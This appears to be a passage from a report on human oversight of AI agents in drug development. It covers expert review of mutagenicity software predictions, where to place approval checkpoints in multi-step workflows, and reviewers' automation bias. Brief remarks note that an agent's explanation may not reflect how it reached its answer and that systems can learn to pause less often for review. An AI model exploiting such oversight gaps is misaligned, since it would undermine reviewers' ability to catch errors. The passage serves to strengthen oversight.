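The conclusion depended mainly on the test results in step four, because the chemical argument in step two is less reliable than it looks. At a workshop in Tokyo in 2016, an expert used a similar argument to clear another aromatic amine on which the two programs also disagreed. According to Mishima, Hashizume and colleagues (2018), in *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*, participants then pointed out that electron-withdrawing groups can also make such amines more mutagenic if they sit opposite the nitrogen.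 The expert had also found tested relatives, all negative, but participants still concluded that it was hard to call the compound negative without an Ames test. The more than one hundred specialists who attended agreed on several things to check, but not on how similar a "similar structure" has to be or whether an argument from reactivity is enough.

### Mutagens among the confident negatives

Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, had drug companies run both kinds of program on 15,886 of their own chemicals with known Ames results. Of these chemicals, 17.25 per cent were mutagenic, and few were in the programs' training data. The last two rows of this table combine several of the paper's categories.

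| Rule-based program | Statistical program | Chemicals | Mutagenic | Number of mutagens (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% | 750 |
| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% | 190 |
| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% | 90 |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% | 650 |
| One or both out of domain | | 3,959 | 14% | 550 |
| One or both indeterminate, neither out of domain | | 1,746 | 30% | 510 |

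Suppose a company treats every double positive as mutagenic, accepts every double negative and sends everything else to a toxicologist. She reviews 42 per cent of the chemicals, including about half of all the mutagens. Another 27 per cent of the mutagens are double positives, which the company controls anyway. The remaining 24 per cent of the mutagens, about 650 chemicals, are double negatives, which the company accepts as harmless without her review.

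At the prices used in the earlier sign-off calculation, a quick look was worthwhile above an error rate of 0.5 per cent and a full reassessment above 6, so a rate of 8 per cent is high enough to justify a full reassessment. If the impurity agent's forty impurities resembled these chemicals, about twenty would be double negatives and one or two of those would be mutagenic. The guideline doesn't require anyone to look at the double negatives. Amberg and colleagues describe a rapid visual check for clear negatives, in which an expert confirms that the programs haven't missed an alert. Lhasa Limited's *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) goes further than the guideline and calls expert review essential for every impurity. But it also supplies a stock sentence for easy cases, stating that there is "no reason to doubt these predictions", which a reviewer could paste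 in without having checked them.

An out-of-domain result is a surprisingly weak warning. About a quarter of the chemicals had one, and they were less likely to be mutagenic than the average chemical in the study. When the rule-based program was negative and the statistical program was out of domain, 11.8 per cent were mutagenic. If the statistical program also gave a probability below 0.2, which it can do even for an unfamiliar molecule, the share was 8.8 per cent, close to the share when both programs were negative. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of these molecules are new drugs or close relatives, which are unusual but have no reactive parts. A toxicologist with limited time should therefore start with the conflicts and indeterminate results, where the models have relevant but conflicting data.

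The 8 per cent is approximate. Companies have tended to test the impurities they were already worried about, so the collection may not represent all the impurities that form in a synthesis. The Ames test doesn't always give the same result when repeated, so some of the 650 may be test errors. The programs have also changed since 2018.

### How often experts change a call

Amberg and colleagues also report that between May 2016 and April 2017 the FDA ran software from three suppliers on 519 impurities, combined the predictions for each impurity into a consensus, and had its own experts review it. The experts agreed with the consensus 87 per cent of the time.

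| Consensus of the models | Changed to negative | Changed to positive | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | – | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Positive | 4.2% | – | 95.8% |
| Indeterminate | 61% | 11% | 28% |

These figures measure how often experts changed a call, but not whether they were right. Amberg and colleagues nevertheless use them to argue that most indeterminate predictions "are not meaningful signals" and that reviewers can readily downgrade them. This argument is circular, because the only evidence that the signals meant nothing is that the experts dismissed them.

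In Amberg and colleagues' company data, about 20 per cent of chemicals were mutagenic when at least one of the two programs gave an indeterminate result and neither gave a positive one. As a rough check, this makes the FDA experts' totals believable, since they called 11 per cent of indeterminate cases positive and left 28 per cent open. But reviewers making the same number of each call at random would have produced the same percentages.

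In a later FDA study of 1,002 impurities, experts overturned 26 per cent of the default predictions, according to Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*. They downgraded 24 per cent of the positives, upgraded 4.6 per cent of the negatives and resolved 91 per cent of the equivocal cases. Two common reasons for overturning a positive prediction were that the mutagens behind it contained another alert that the impurity lacked, or had the same alert in different chemical surroundings. Those are good reasons, and they suggest that the review was substantive. However, the share of positives downgraded was almost six times as high as in the first study, and without Ames results for most of the impurities, nobody can tell which rate was closer to correct. The later study's check against known Ames results covered only 36 compounds.

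When a company submits its own review, the FDA's reviewers check it for consistency but don't re-run the predictions. Amberg and colleagues list reasons reviewers refer a case to the agency's specialists, who may re-run them. These include unfamiliar or outdated software, poor documentation, the use of only one method, and a conclusion that conflicts with the predictions without an explanation. The specialists received 217 such requests in 2016, nine in ten of them for generic drugs. Two well-documented negative predictions from current software give the reviewer none of these reasons for a referral, so if they are wrong, the FDA will probably miss the error too.

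### How often experts are right

Comparing the calls made before and after review with Ames results shows whether reviews make predictions more accurate. Foster and colleagues did this for a workshop in 2019, whose organizers had picked 20 compounds that they expected to be hard for the software to predict. Foster and colleagues left out three acid halides because their Ames results depend on the solvent. One common solvent reacts with such compounds to form a mutagen, so the same chemical can test positive in one laboratory and negative in another. Of the other 17 compounds, eight were mutagenic.

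| | Mutagens caught | Mutagens missed | Harmless, called harmless | Harmless, called mutagenic | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek and Sarah combined | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| After expert review | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Expert review raised the number of correct definite calls from 5 of 14 to 11 of 16. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and the number of missed mutagens fell only from three to two.

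With only 17 compounds, a few different judgements would have changed the result, and Foster and colleagues advise caution about the sample size. They all work for the company that sells the software, which has an interest in showing that experts who use it do well. The compounds were also unusually hard to assess. The company's two programs normally agree on 70 to 85 per cent of chemicals, so the exercise can't show how much a review adds on a typical list.

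*In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential* (Dobo, Greene and colleagues, 2012), an industry survey, is larger and addresses the more dangerous error, which is clearing a mutagenic compound. Two years before the guideline, eight companies reported Ames test results for compounds they had predicted to be harmless. Of 566 compounds cleared by software alone, 35 (6 per cent) were mutagenic, compared with 5 of 408 (1 per cent) cleared by both the software and an expert. People often quote this as a rise in accuracy from 94 to 99 per cent.

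The two groups come from partly different companies, though, so it is better to use the five that reported both figures.

| Company | Cleared by software | Of which mutagenic | Also cleared by an expert | Of which mutagenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | 6 | 62 | 2 |
| 4 | 196 | 16 | 180 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 57 | 2 |
| 6 | 50 | 3 | 48 | 1 |
| Total | 402 | 31 | 376 | 5 |

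The experts apparently caught 26 (84 per cent) of the 31 mutagens that the software had missed. Judging by the figures, they also wrongly flagged none of the 371 harmless compounds.

That result is too good to accept without qualification. Companies didn't test every compound, so one that an expert wrongly flagged could have gone straight to a tighter limit without an Ames test to reveal the mistake. Correct flags could have gone untested in the same way. Dobo and colleagues write that the predictions came before the Ames tests, but Company 4, which supplied 16 of the 26 catches, had since changed software and re-ran its compounds through the new program for the survey. Without Company 4, the experts caught 10 of 15, or 67 per cent. The survey also left out compounds that the software had predicted to be mutagenic, so it can't be used to estimate how often experts wrongly cleared one of those.

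Even so, this is the best evidence that expert review catches dangerous errors in this field. It is consistent with *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* (Sutter, Amberg and colleagues, 2013), which found that negative predictions were right at least 78 per cent of the time in every company surveyed, and often more than 90 per cent of the time after further expert review. The survey is also relevant to the double negatives, because experts at most of these companies reviewed compounds for which the software had found no alert, and an uncertainty trigger would have sent them few of those.

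### Whether experts agree

In *Results of a round-robin exercise on read-across*, Benfenati, Belli and colleagues (2016) gave people from universities, consultancies, industry and regulators nine substances whose Ames results nobody in the exercise knew. Participants could use any software, but had to base their judgements partly on similar substances that had been tested. They returned 93 answers on mutagenicity. Only one of the nine was mutagenic, and no one judged it non-mutagenic. But 42 per cent of the definite answers were wrong, all of them false positives.

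Participants mostly agreed that four of the substances were mutagenic, but three of those four were not. Whether they agreed depended heavily on their software. Those who used only the program ToxRead, which shows the relevant relatives and alerts in one picture, gave the same answer on all seven substances where a comparison was possible. Those who used only the OECD QSAR Toolbox, in which each user chooses how to search for relatives, disagreed on seven out of eight. Two toxicologists may therefore agree because they looked at the same screen, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

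Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Of the 49 definite answers given with high certainty, 18 were wrong. Participants who called themselves experts never answered "not sure", and 6 of their 16 answers were wrong. Regulators answered "not sure" 7 times out of 20. The exercise was small, many participants were new to the method, and the substances were not drug impurities, so the error rate can't be applied to a drug company's toxicologists. Experienced reviewers do differ, though. Foster and colleagues accept that experts may classify the same compound differently, and *Bridging science and curriculum* (2026), an article on training toxicologists, calls expert review "inherently subjective".

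ICH has done little about this. The 2023 version of the guideline keeps the 2017 wording on expert review, and the next planned addition concerns nitrosamines, a family of especially potent carcinogens. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *ICH releases guidelines on developing medicines for pregnant population* that ICH published a concept paper for this addition in 2025. The work plan in USP's *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities* schedules a draft for comment in May 2027 and adoption a year later.

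### From toxicity software to agents

An agent that relies on these programs will miss the mutagens they miss, even if it follows the guideline correctly. The industry survey suggests that a toxicologist could find a good share of these errors if the company sent her the confident negative predictions, or at least the ones where an error would do the most harm.

However, the expert needs knowledge that the software lacks. Three companies in the survey reported that their experts had caught boronic acids, a family of reagents that the programs of the time failed to flag, and two mentioned certain aromatic amines. Some experts also searched unpublished company data. This advantage shrinks whenever a supplier adds the missing knowledge to its program, so a detection rate measured in 2012 probably overstates the rate for a reviewer using current software on the same kinds of chemicals.

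The suppliers are also automating the review. Lhasa Limited's software now presents its predictions with arguments for resolving them, such as a note that the mutagens behind a positive prediction contain a group that the impurity lacks. This saves time, and the toxicologist can check the note against the structures on the screen. An agent built on a language model can write the whole review, including a mechanism, similar compounds that have been tested, and a conclusion. The toxicologist would then judge a finished argument instead of building one. To do that properly, she would have to confirm that each similar compound exists, that it tested negative and that the agent hadn't left out one that tested positive. This could take as long as doing the review herself.

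Reviewers under ICH M7 have other advantages that most reviewers of agents lack. Derek's alerts come with a written mechanism and Sarah shows the tested chemicals behind its prediction, whereas an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The question has two possible answers, and if the expert can't decide, the company can run an Ames test or apply the stricter limit. The agent's first task, listing the likely impurities, has none of these advantages. If the agent leaves one out, the programs never assess it, the toxicologist has no prediction to review, and she can find the omission only by working through the synthesis route herself.

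## Where to place checkpoints in a multi-step workflow

The impurity agent lists impurities in stage one, and everything it does afterwards depends on that list. If it leaves an impurity out, how much a toxicologist can do about the error depends on when the workflow stops for her review.

### How errors travel

Suppose a workflow has ten stages, each of which goes right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all ten go right is

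$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) quote this figure for their ten-stage system, in which AI agents carry out systematic reviews of medical studies. They add that it "substantially overstates the problem" for three reasons. People correct some errors at the system's checkpoints. Ordinary statistical software does the calculations, so a language model can't get them wrong. And many errors don't spread, because a study that the model wrongly excludes is simply missing from the analysis.

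These reasons are weaker than they look. Only one of the ten stages is statistical, and removing it raises the 60 per cent only to 63. The 60 per cent is also the share of runs with no error anywhere, so a missing study lowers it whether or not the mistake spreads. The damage depends on which study is missing, since leaving out the largest trial could reverse a result that leaving out a small one may hardly change. Lin and Yeh haven't measured how many errors their human checkpoints correct.

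Real pipelines also depart from the figure because errors at different steps are often correlated and agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. The multiplication also leaves out where an error is discovered, which can be many steps after it began. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a machine-learning idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. Stage 17, which drafts the paper, is the first to stop if the experiments have produced no usable numbers. Of 13 runs that failed to produce a valid paper, 11 stopped there, but the causes were in earlier stages. Some runs lacked software or couldn't load a dataset, and others had a design too big for the computing budget.

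Some errors pass even that check. In one run, the system compared eight ways of validating a model and got identical zeros for all eight. An automatic warning fired, but the run continued. The zeros then passed the check on the paper's numbers because they were real measurements. Similarly, the impurity agent's figure of 600 parts per million is correct, but the agent compares it with the wrong limit.

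### What a reviewer can see and what she can undo

A company can ask an expert to approve the agent's plan, each action, an intermediate result or the final output. A reviewer who comes in later has more to look at and can change less.

| She approves | She can see | She can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The intended method, but no results | Everything |
| Each action | One step at a time, without its consequences | That step and whatever follows it |
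| An intermediate result | Finished classifications and their evidence | Everything that depends on them, until the plant starts |
| The final output | The whole job, mostly in summary | The document and the use of the batch, but not its manufacture |

An expert can sign off on the plan before the agent starts work. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs instruments in a self-driving laboratory. A person approves each campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and budget of injections. The agent then submits samples, analyses the results, remeasures failures and closes the campaign by itself. This is reasonable when the approved budget caps the waste. But approving the plan can't catch a misclassified impurity, because the agent hasn't classified anything yet.

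It can catch ambiguity, though. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the software prompts the agent to look for unresolved choices in a plan before carrying it out. If the agent can't settle one that matters, it asks the user before doing any work that depends on the answer. Ideally, this is when the agent would ask whether the daily dose is 100 or 200 milligrams.

**Each action.** Requiring sign-off on every action gives the most control in theory, but the toxicologist would spend her day approving database queries, and she would tire. She could also learn little from a single query about whether the classification it leads to will be right. If a person does have to approve an action, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, recommends a fixed bundle of information instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the proposed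 change, its preconditions, the required checks, a gradual rollout plan, the conditions for reversing the change and links to the evidence. Most of this would be useful when the impurity agent sends its limits to the plant. But the manufacture of a batch can't be reversed, so that entry would be empty, which is a good sign that the step needs a sign-off.

One place for a checkpoint is after an intermediate result. *TSAssistant* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the drug company Roche that drafts reports on the safety risks of acting on a particular target in the body. Experts review each report section by section so that a mistake in one section, such as misstating the effect of switching off a gene in an animal, doesn't carry over into the summary.

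Their test of the corrections also favours early review. An expert made 12 requests for improvements, and the agent changed 470 sentences in response, improving 72.6 per cent of them and making 5.3 per cent worse. In the section on genetic evidence, 4 of 135 changes did harm, compared with 9 of 96 in the overall risk assessment, which draws on all the other sections. Changes made to reconcile statements in different sections were harmful most often, at 14.3 per cent. One expert judged all the sentences and the counts are small, but it makes sense that a conclusion is harder to correct than one of the facts behind it.

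The **final output** is the only checkpoint where a person can catch errors from every stage, but the document may hide them, as the impurity agent's draft hides its wrong classification.

Some of these reviews don't need a person. In *VALG* (2026), a system for research on machine-learning theory, human experts choose the research question and the theorem to prove, then separate agents check the proof against set criteria. The company could likewise have the toxicologist review the class and have software check the conversion from class and dose to limit, which is arithmetic.

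### One checkpoint in five stages

Suppose each of the impurity agent's five stages independently has a 5 per cent chance of introducing an error, and any uncorrected error makes the final result wrong. Without a checkpoint, $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6 per cent, of projects end with an error. The company can run only one review. The toxicologist corrects 80 per cent of the projects that already contain an error at that point, and she never introduces an error into a correct one.

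At the end, her review leaves a fifth of 22.6 per cent, which is 4.5 per cent. After stage two, 9.75 per cent of projects contain an error and she leaves 1.95 per cent, but three more stages follow:

$$1 - 0.9805 \times 0.95^3 = 15.9\%$$

The table adds a review after stage three and a combination of two reviews.

| Checkpoint | Final result wrong | Batch made from a wrong list or class | Batch made from a wrong list, class or limit |
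|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 9.75% | 14.3% |
| After stage 2 | 15.9% | 1.95% | 6.9% |
| After stage 3 | 12.3% | 1.95% | 2.9% |
| After stage 5 | 4.5% | 9.75% | 14.3% |
| After stages 3 and 5 | 2.5% | 1.95% | 2.9% |

If there is only one review, placing it at the end gives by far the best final result. But the plant makes the batch after stage three, and with a review only at the end, 9.75 per cent of batches are based on a wrong list or a wrong class. Moving the review to stage two cuts that to 1.95 per cent, or 78 fewer such batches per 1,000 projects. The toxicologist can find the same errors at stage five, but correcting one then means throwing away a batch and making another.

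A checkpoint should come just before any irreversible step and cover everything that step relies on. Here, that means after stage three, because a wrong limit set at that stage also goes into the batch. A review there matches or beats one after stage two in every column, provided the toxicologist still catches 80 per cent of the errors. She might not, because the agent's output at stage three is a table of limits that reduces each classification to one word. She would have to catch more than 52 per cent to leave fewer wrong batches than the earlier review. The company can help by giving her the structures and predictions along with the limits.

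The table overstates the benefit of the final review, because the last document does not show the evidence the toxicologist needs. If she caught only 30 per cent of errors there, 15.8 per cent of final results would be wrong, about the same as with a review after stage two. The last row is also optimistic, because it assumes that the second review catches 80 per cent of the errors the first one missed. That is unlikely if the same toxicologist looks at the same evidence twice.

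Early review also helps people catch similar errors elsewhere, a benefit the table leaves out. If the toxicologist finds after stage two that the agent has misjudged one aromatic amine, she can check the others on the list, and the company can check other projects that use the same software before they reach the plant. The agent also has less work to redo, which could be a large benefit if agents tend to go wrong early, as they did in the simulated household tasks.

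### Spacing a limited number of reviews

With more stages and several reviews, the company also has to decide how far apart to put them. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an agent that builds something, such as a report, in $T$ stages. A person knows exactly what she wants, but the agent has only a partial description. She reviews the draft at $K$ of the stages, and the agent revises everything so far and carries on. The model rests on these assumptions:

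- The expected error at a stage depends only on $r$, the number of stages since the last review, and rises with it. Call it $\rho(r)$.
- The next review cuts that error to a fixed fraction $\kappa$. Stages after the last review keep their full error.
- What a later stage requires doesn't depend on what the agent has drafted since the last review.
- A review at stage $s$ costs $c(s)$, which rises with $s$ because the draft gets longer.

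If $d_0, \dots, d_{K-1}$ are the gaps before each review and $d_K$ is the stretch after the last one, the total loss is

$$\kappa \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \sum_{r=1}^{d_j} \rho(r) \;+\; \sum_{r=1}^{d_K} \rho(r) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} c(s_k)$$

Luo and Ding prove that every schedule that minimizes this has gaps that never shrink from one review to the next:

$$d_0 \le d_1 \le \dots \le d_{K-1}$$

If reviews took no effort, near-equal gaps between them would be best. Errors grow with time since the last review, so lengthening one gap adds more error than shortening another removes. This rule doesn't cover the final stretch, $d_K$, which can be shorter than the gaps before it. When longer drafts take more effort to read, the reviews should come earlier. If that effort rises steeply enough, all $K$ reviews belong in the first $K$ stages.

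Luo and Ding tested six schedules, each with three reviews across ten stages. In one task, an agent wrote the "related work" section for each of 40 research papers. In the other, it built ten web pages. Language models acted as the reviewer and scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Related work, score | Text the reviewer read (tokens) | Web pages, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
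| None | – | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Any review was better than none. In the writing task, timing made almost no difference to quality, since the scores with reviews differ by about as much as their standard errors, but early reviews gave the reviewer less to read. On the web pages, saving all three reviews for the end hurt quality. Four of the five schedules with reviews obey the rule, including the most evenly spaced one, so the experiments mainly show that leaving every review until late is a bad idea. They don't show which of the permitted schedules to choose.

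The model also has no irreversible steps, which matters a lot for the impurity agent. Luo and Ding give an exact method for the case where uncertainty grows steadily and reading costs are proportional to length. With $\kappa$ at 0.2, roughly a reviewer who removes 80 per cent of the error, and one of their example costs, the method places three reviews in ten stages, after stages 1, 4 and 9. With the same settings, it places one review in the impurity agent's five stages, after stage 4. If there are two reviews, it places them after stages 1 and 4. Either way, the plant makes the batch from classifications that nobody has reviewed. A company should therefore place the reviews that irreversible steps require first, and use the principle only to space out the rest.

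### Which parts of a case to send

At each checkpoint, the expert doesn't have to review everything. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, treat a case as a set of aspects. An AI system assesses all of them cheaply, and an expert assesses only a few. Under a linear model, the value of asking her about a single aspect $j$ is

$$R_j = \beta_j^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(H_{j,\perp})$$

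Here $H_{j,\perp}$ is the part of her judgement that the AI's assessments can't predict, and $\beta_j$ measures how much that part matters for the final decision. Asking her is worthwhile only if both factors are large. If a model always scores too high but ranks cases as she would, there is little to ask her about, because a simple correction fixes the scores.

They tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used assessments of ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, to predict the average score each paper's reviewers gave it. With GPT-5-mini's assessments alone, the average error was about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects cut the error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten. For the other two models tested, the error with three human-judged aspects was within 0.013 points of the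 error with all ten.

The best three aspects were the same for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is and how significant it is. A fixed checklist therefore did as well as the formula. Choosing aspects at random, or choosing those where the AI and the human seemed most likely to disagree, did much worse. A trigger based on expected disagreement can use the expert's time on differences that don't affect the decision.

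In this study, a language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews; no experts were asked for them directly. The scores to be predicted came from the same reviews, which makes the match look better than it would be in use. Tan and colleagues checked this by taking the judgements from one reviewer and the score from the others. Human judgements on three aspects then closed 89 to 95 per cent of the gap between the AI alone and the AI with all ten human judgements, compared with 94 to 98 per cent when both came from the same reviews. The scores also reflect reviewers' opinions of a paper, so the study can't show that any decision was right.

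The formula never selected ethics, because at most 3.8 per cent of reviews mentioned it and the formula gives almost no value to a judgement that hardly varies. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always assess such aspects, and doing so added one question and barely reduced accuracy. Drug development has many checks of this kind. If the agent omits an impurity in only one project in a hundred, a rule trained on past projects would soon drop the toxicologist's check of the list.

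*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) addresses the related problem of dividing human checks among parallel tasks. The best number of checks for each task is proportional to $\sqrt{wA/c}$, where $w$ is the task's importance, $A$ is the variation that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, and $c$ is the cost of a check. In a real survey with 68 questions, the paper's method, which learns $A$ as answers come in, needed at most 4.5 per cent fewer human answers than an even split. An even split is a decent starting point unless the tasks differ a lot in importance, cost or difficulty.

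### Gates in working systems

Lin and Yeh's system for systematic reviews has five mandatory human gates. At four of them, a person defines the question and the criteria for including studies, resolves disagreements in screening, chooses the type of statistical analysis, and judges the quality of the evidence. The fifth is interpreting the results according to the paper's text, but reviewing flagged items in the extracted data according to its table of stages.

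A mandatory gate can still leave most of the work unreviewed by a person, as the screening gate does. The same model screens every study twice with a little randomness, and the person resolves the disagreements. She never sees a study that the model wrongly excludes both times. So the gate is mandatory for the project, but for each study it is triggered only by disagreement, and like other triggered gates it can miss confident errors.

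Lin and Yeh call the gates "trust-building mechanisms" rather than proven improvements and say that human oversight might make the results worse. A rival system, otto-SR, reproduced 12 published reviews with full automation and found 96.7 per cent of the relevant studies during screening.

Risk tiers instead withhold whole classes of action from the agent. The top tier of Acharya's scheme covers safety reports, trial protocol changes and regulatory submissions, each of which needs an electronic signature. His agents have limited write access, so they can prepare a change to a regulated system but can't complete it. Similarly, the laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* can't approve its own campaign, run an unregistered sample, exceed the injection budget or delete records. A person can also revoke its permission to act at any time, effective before its next action. These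 limits don't depend on the agent's confidence or on whether it recognizes that an action is important.

Tiered checkpoints depend on someone putting each action in the right tier. An irreversible step can rely on the output of a reversible one, so a company should assign tiers by what depends on an output as well as by the type of task. Developers may also have a reason to leave out approval gates. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for chemistry, ranks systems by autonomy, and a mandatory approval before routine physical steps lowers a system's level. Monitoring and an emergency stop don't necessarily lower it.

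Many drug manufacturers already use review by exception for batch records, which document how the plant made each batch. Software compares the entries in an electronic record with preset limits, and the quality unit concentrates on entries outside them. This works well for temperatures and weights because the company decides in advance what is acceptable. But the method relies on the limits being correct. It would miss the misclassified impurity, whose level is below the agent's wrong limit. If the company wants to review the batch this way, an expert has to approve the limits first.

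### Runs with and without human checkpoints

The most direct comparison of checkpoint placements comes from computing rather than a laboratory. Liu and colleagues ran *AutoResearchClaw* on ten machine-learning topics with seven schedules of human input. They scored each valid paper from 1 to 10 and counted those scoring 5 or more as accepted.

| Schedule | Reviews | Valid papers, of 10 | Average score | Accepted, of 10 topics |
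|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three before the experiments | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three after the experiments | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed gates, early and late | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six targeted points | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early and late reviews fixed different problems. On one topic, an early review cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, few enough for the system to run. Late reviews made the claims match the results but couldn't supply missing results. The schedule with six targeted checkpoints fixed both kinds of problems and had the best scores.

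Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed reviews are better than approval of every stage, because plain approvals "add noise without information". That explanation is doubtful. The interventions were scripted, and each schedule was supposed to receive the same input at the stages it covered. The every-stage schedule covered the same six points, and it is hard to see how 17 additional empty approvals could make a paper worse. With only ten topics, the difference between seven acceptances and five could easily be chance. The result does suggest that most of the extra approvals were useless, which is enough reason to drop them if they take up an expert's time.

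Their system can also learn where to pause for review. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has overridden it and less often where she has approved its output. This works if her approvals mean that the output was right. If she approves everything without reading it, the system learns to pause less often, even when its output is wrong.

*Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (Kim, Myaskovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of designing small proteins that stick to FAP, an enzyme and drug target. In the first, a researcher worked alone. In the second, a researcher chose which region of the enzyme to target and left the rest to an agent. In the third, the agent did everything. All three had the same limit on computing time. The team then tested 1,250 designs from each by displaying them on the surface of yeast cells.

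| Who decided | Designs that passed the computer screen | Computing time (GPU-hours) | Designs recovered in yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 5.06% | 133 | 50 |
| Researcher set the region, agent did the rest | 9.33% | 77 | 67 |
| Agent alone | 6.18% | 124 | 105 |

The combination of researcher and agent did best in the computer tests, but the agent alone did best in yeast. The team also repeated the combination with two changes to how the software scored designs. That run also recovered 105, so the scoring may matter as much as the human's role. The study covered a single target, and the researcher gave direction only at the start and didn't review or sign off on any of the agent's later decisions.

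*FRAGMENTA* (2025) describes agents that adjust a molecule-generating model in response to a medicinal chemist's comments. The system found 13 molecules with good docking scores (computed estimates of how well a molecule fits its target) with a human chemist and an agent, 11 with a simulated chemist, and 7 with a human chemist and a human engineer. A chemist who reviewed the results blind also preferred the molecules from the human chemist and the agent. But the difference between 13 and 11 is small, and docking scores often fail to predict laboratory results.

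None of these experiments tested a sign-off before an irreversible step. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, lists badly placed approval gates, workload and incomplete information among the things that can weaken human review. It calls for directly evaluating the timing and effectiveness of each review. The company with the impurity agent could do this by planting known errors in the lists, classes and limits from old projects. Separate groups of toxicologists would then review the same projects after stage two, three or five, and the company would count the errors each group found.

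## Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

A well-placed checkpoint does little good if the reviewer misses the error. A review works only if she can detect the error, has the time and information to do so, and can stop the process when she finds it.

The review of impurity 23 could fail in three ways. If nobody has tested a similar molecule, the toxicologist can't detect the mistake however long she looks. If she receives only Friday's table of classes and limits, she may have the knowledge but no molecular structure to apply it to. If she spots the error on Monday, after the plant has started, she can only report it. The company can check for these problems in advance by asking what she knows about the chemistry, what she will receive and whether the plant will start before she decides.

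A reviewer can have the knowledge to spot an error, see the output that contains it and be free to reject that output, yet still approve it. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each error was missed by at least 65 per cent of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. One draft attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency, to a stomach bug. Primary care doctors know this condition, but only five of the 20 caught the error. Afterwards, 75 per cent of the doctors said they believed the drafts were safe to use.

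Reviewers also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes two trials in which peer reviewers read papers with known major errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors, and 68 per cent didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training courses helped only a little. To show that AI advice caused a low detection rate, a study therefore has to compare how people decide with wrong advice, with right advice and with none.

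### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among users of medical software. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the clearest measurement, an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped readers, so the wrong ones did less harm than the full gap implies.

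*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) is a randomized trial that includes the missing comparison and is closer to drug quality work. Thirty pharmacists compared pictures of filled prescriptions with reference pictures, 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. The advice showed all of them which features of the pill matched, and showed half of them how certain the AI was as well. The team chose the cases so that the advice was wrong 21 per cent of the time.

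| What the AI advised | No AI | Advice only | Advice with its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting a correct pill | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrongly accepting an incorrect pill | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The percentages are the share of correct decisions. The first column shows how the pharmacists did on the same kinds of prescription without help. The AI's wrong advice to reject a prescription clearly misled them. The second row covers the more dangerous mistake, but each pharmacist saw only two such cases with AI advice. The last two figures in that row represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, so they can't show whether displaying the uncertainty protects against this mistake.

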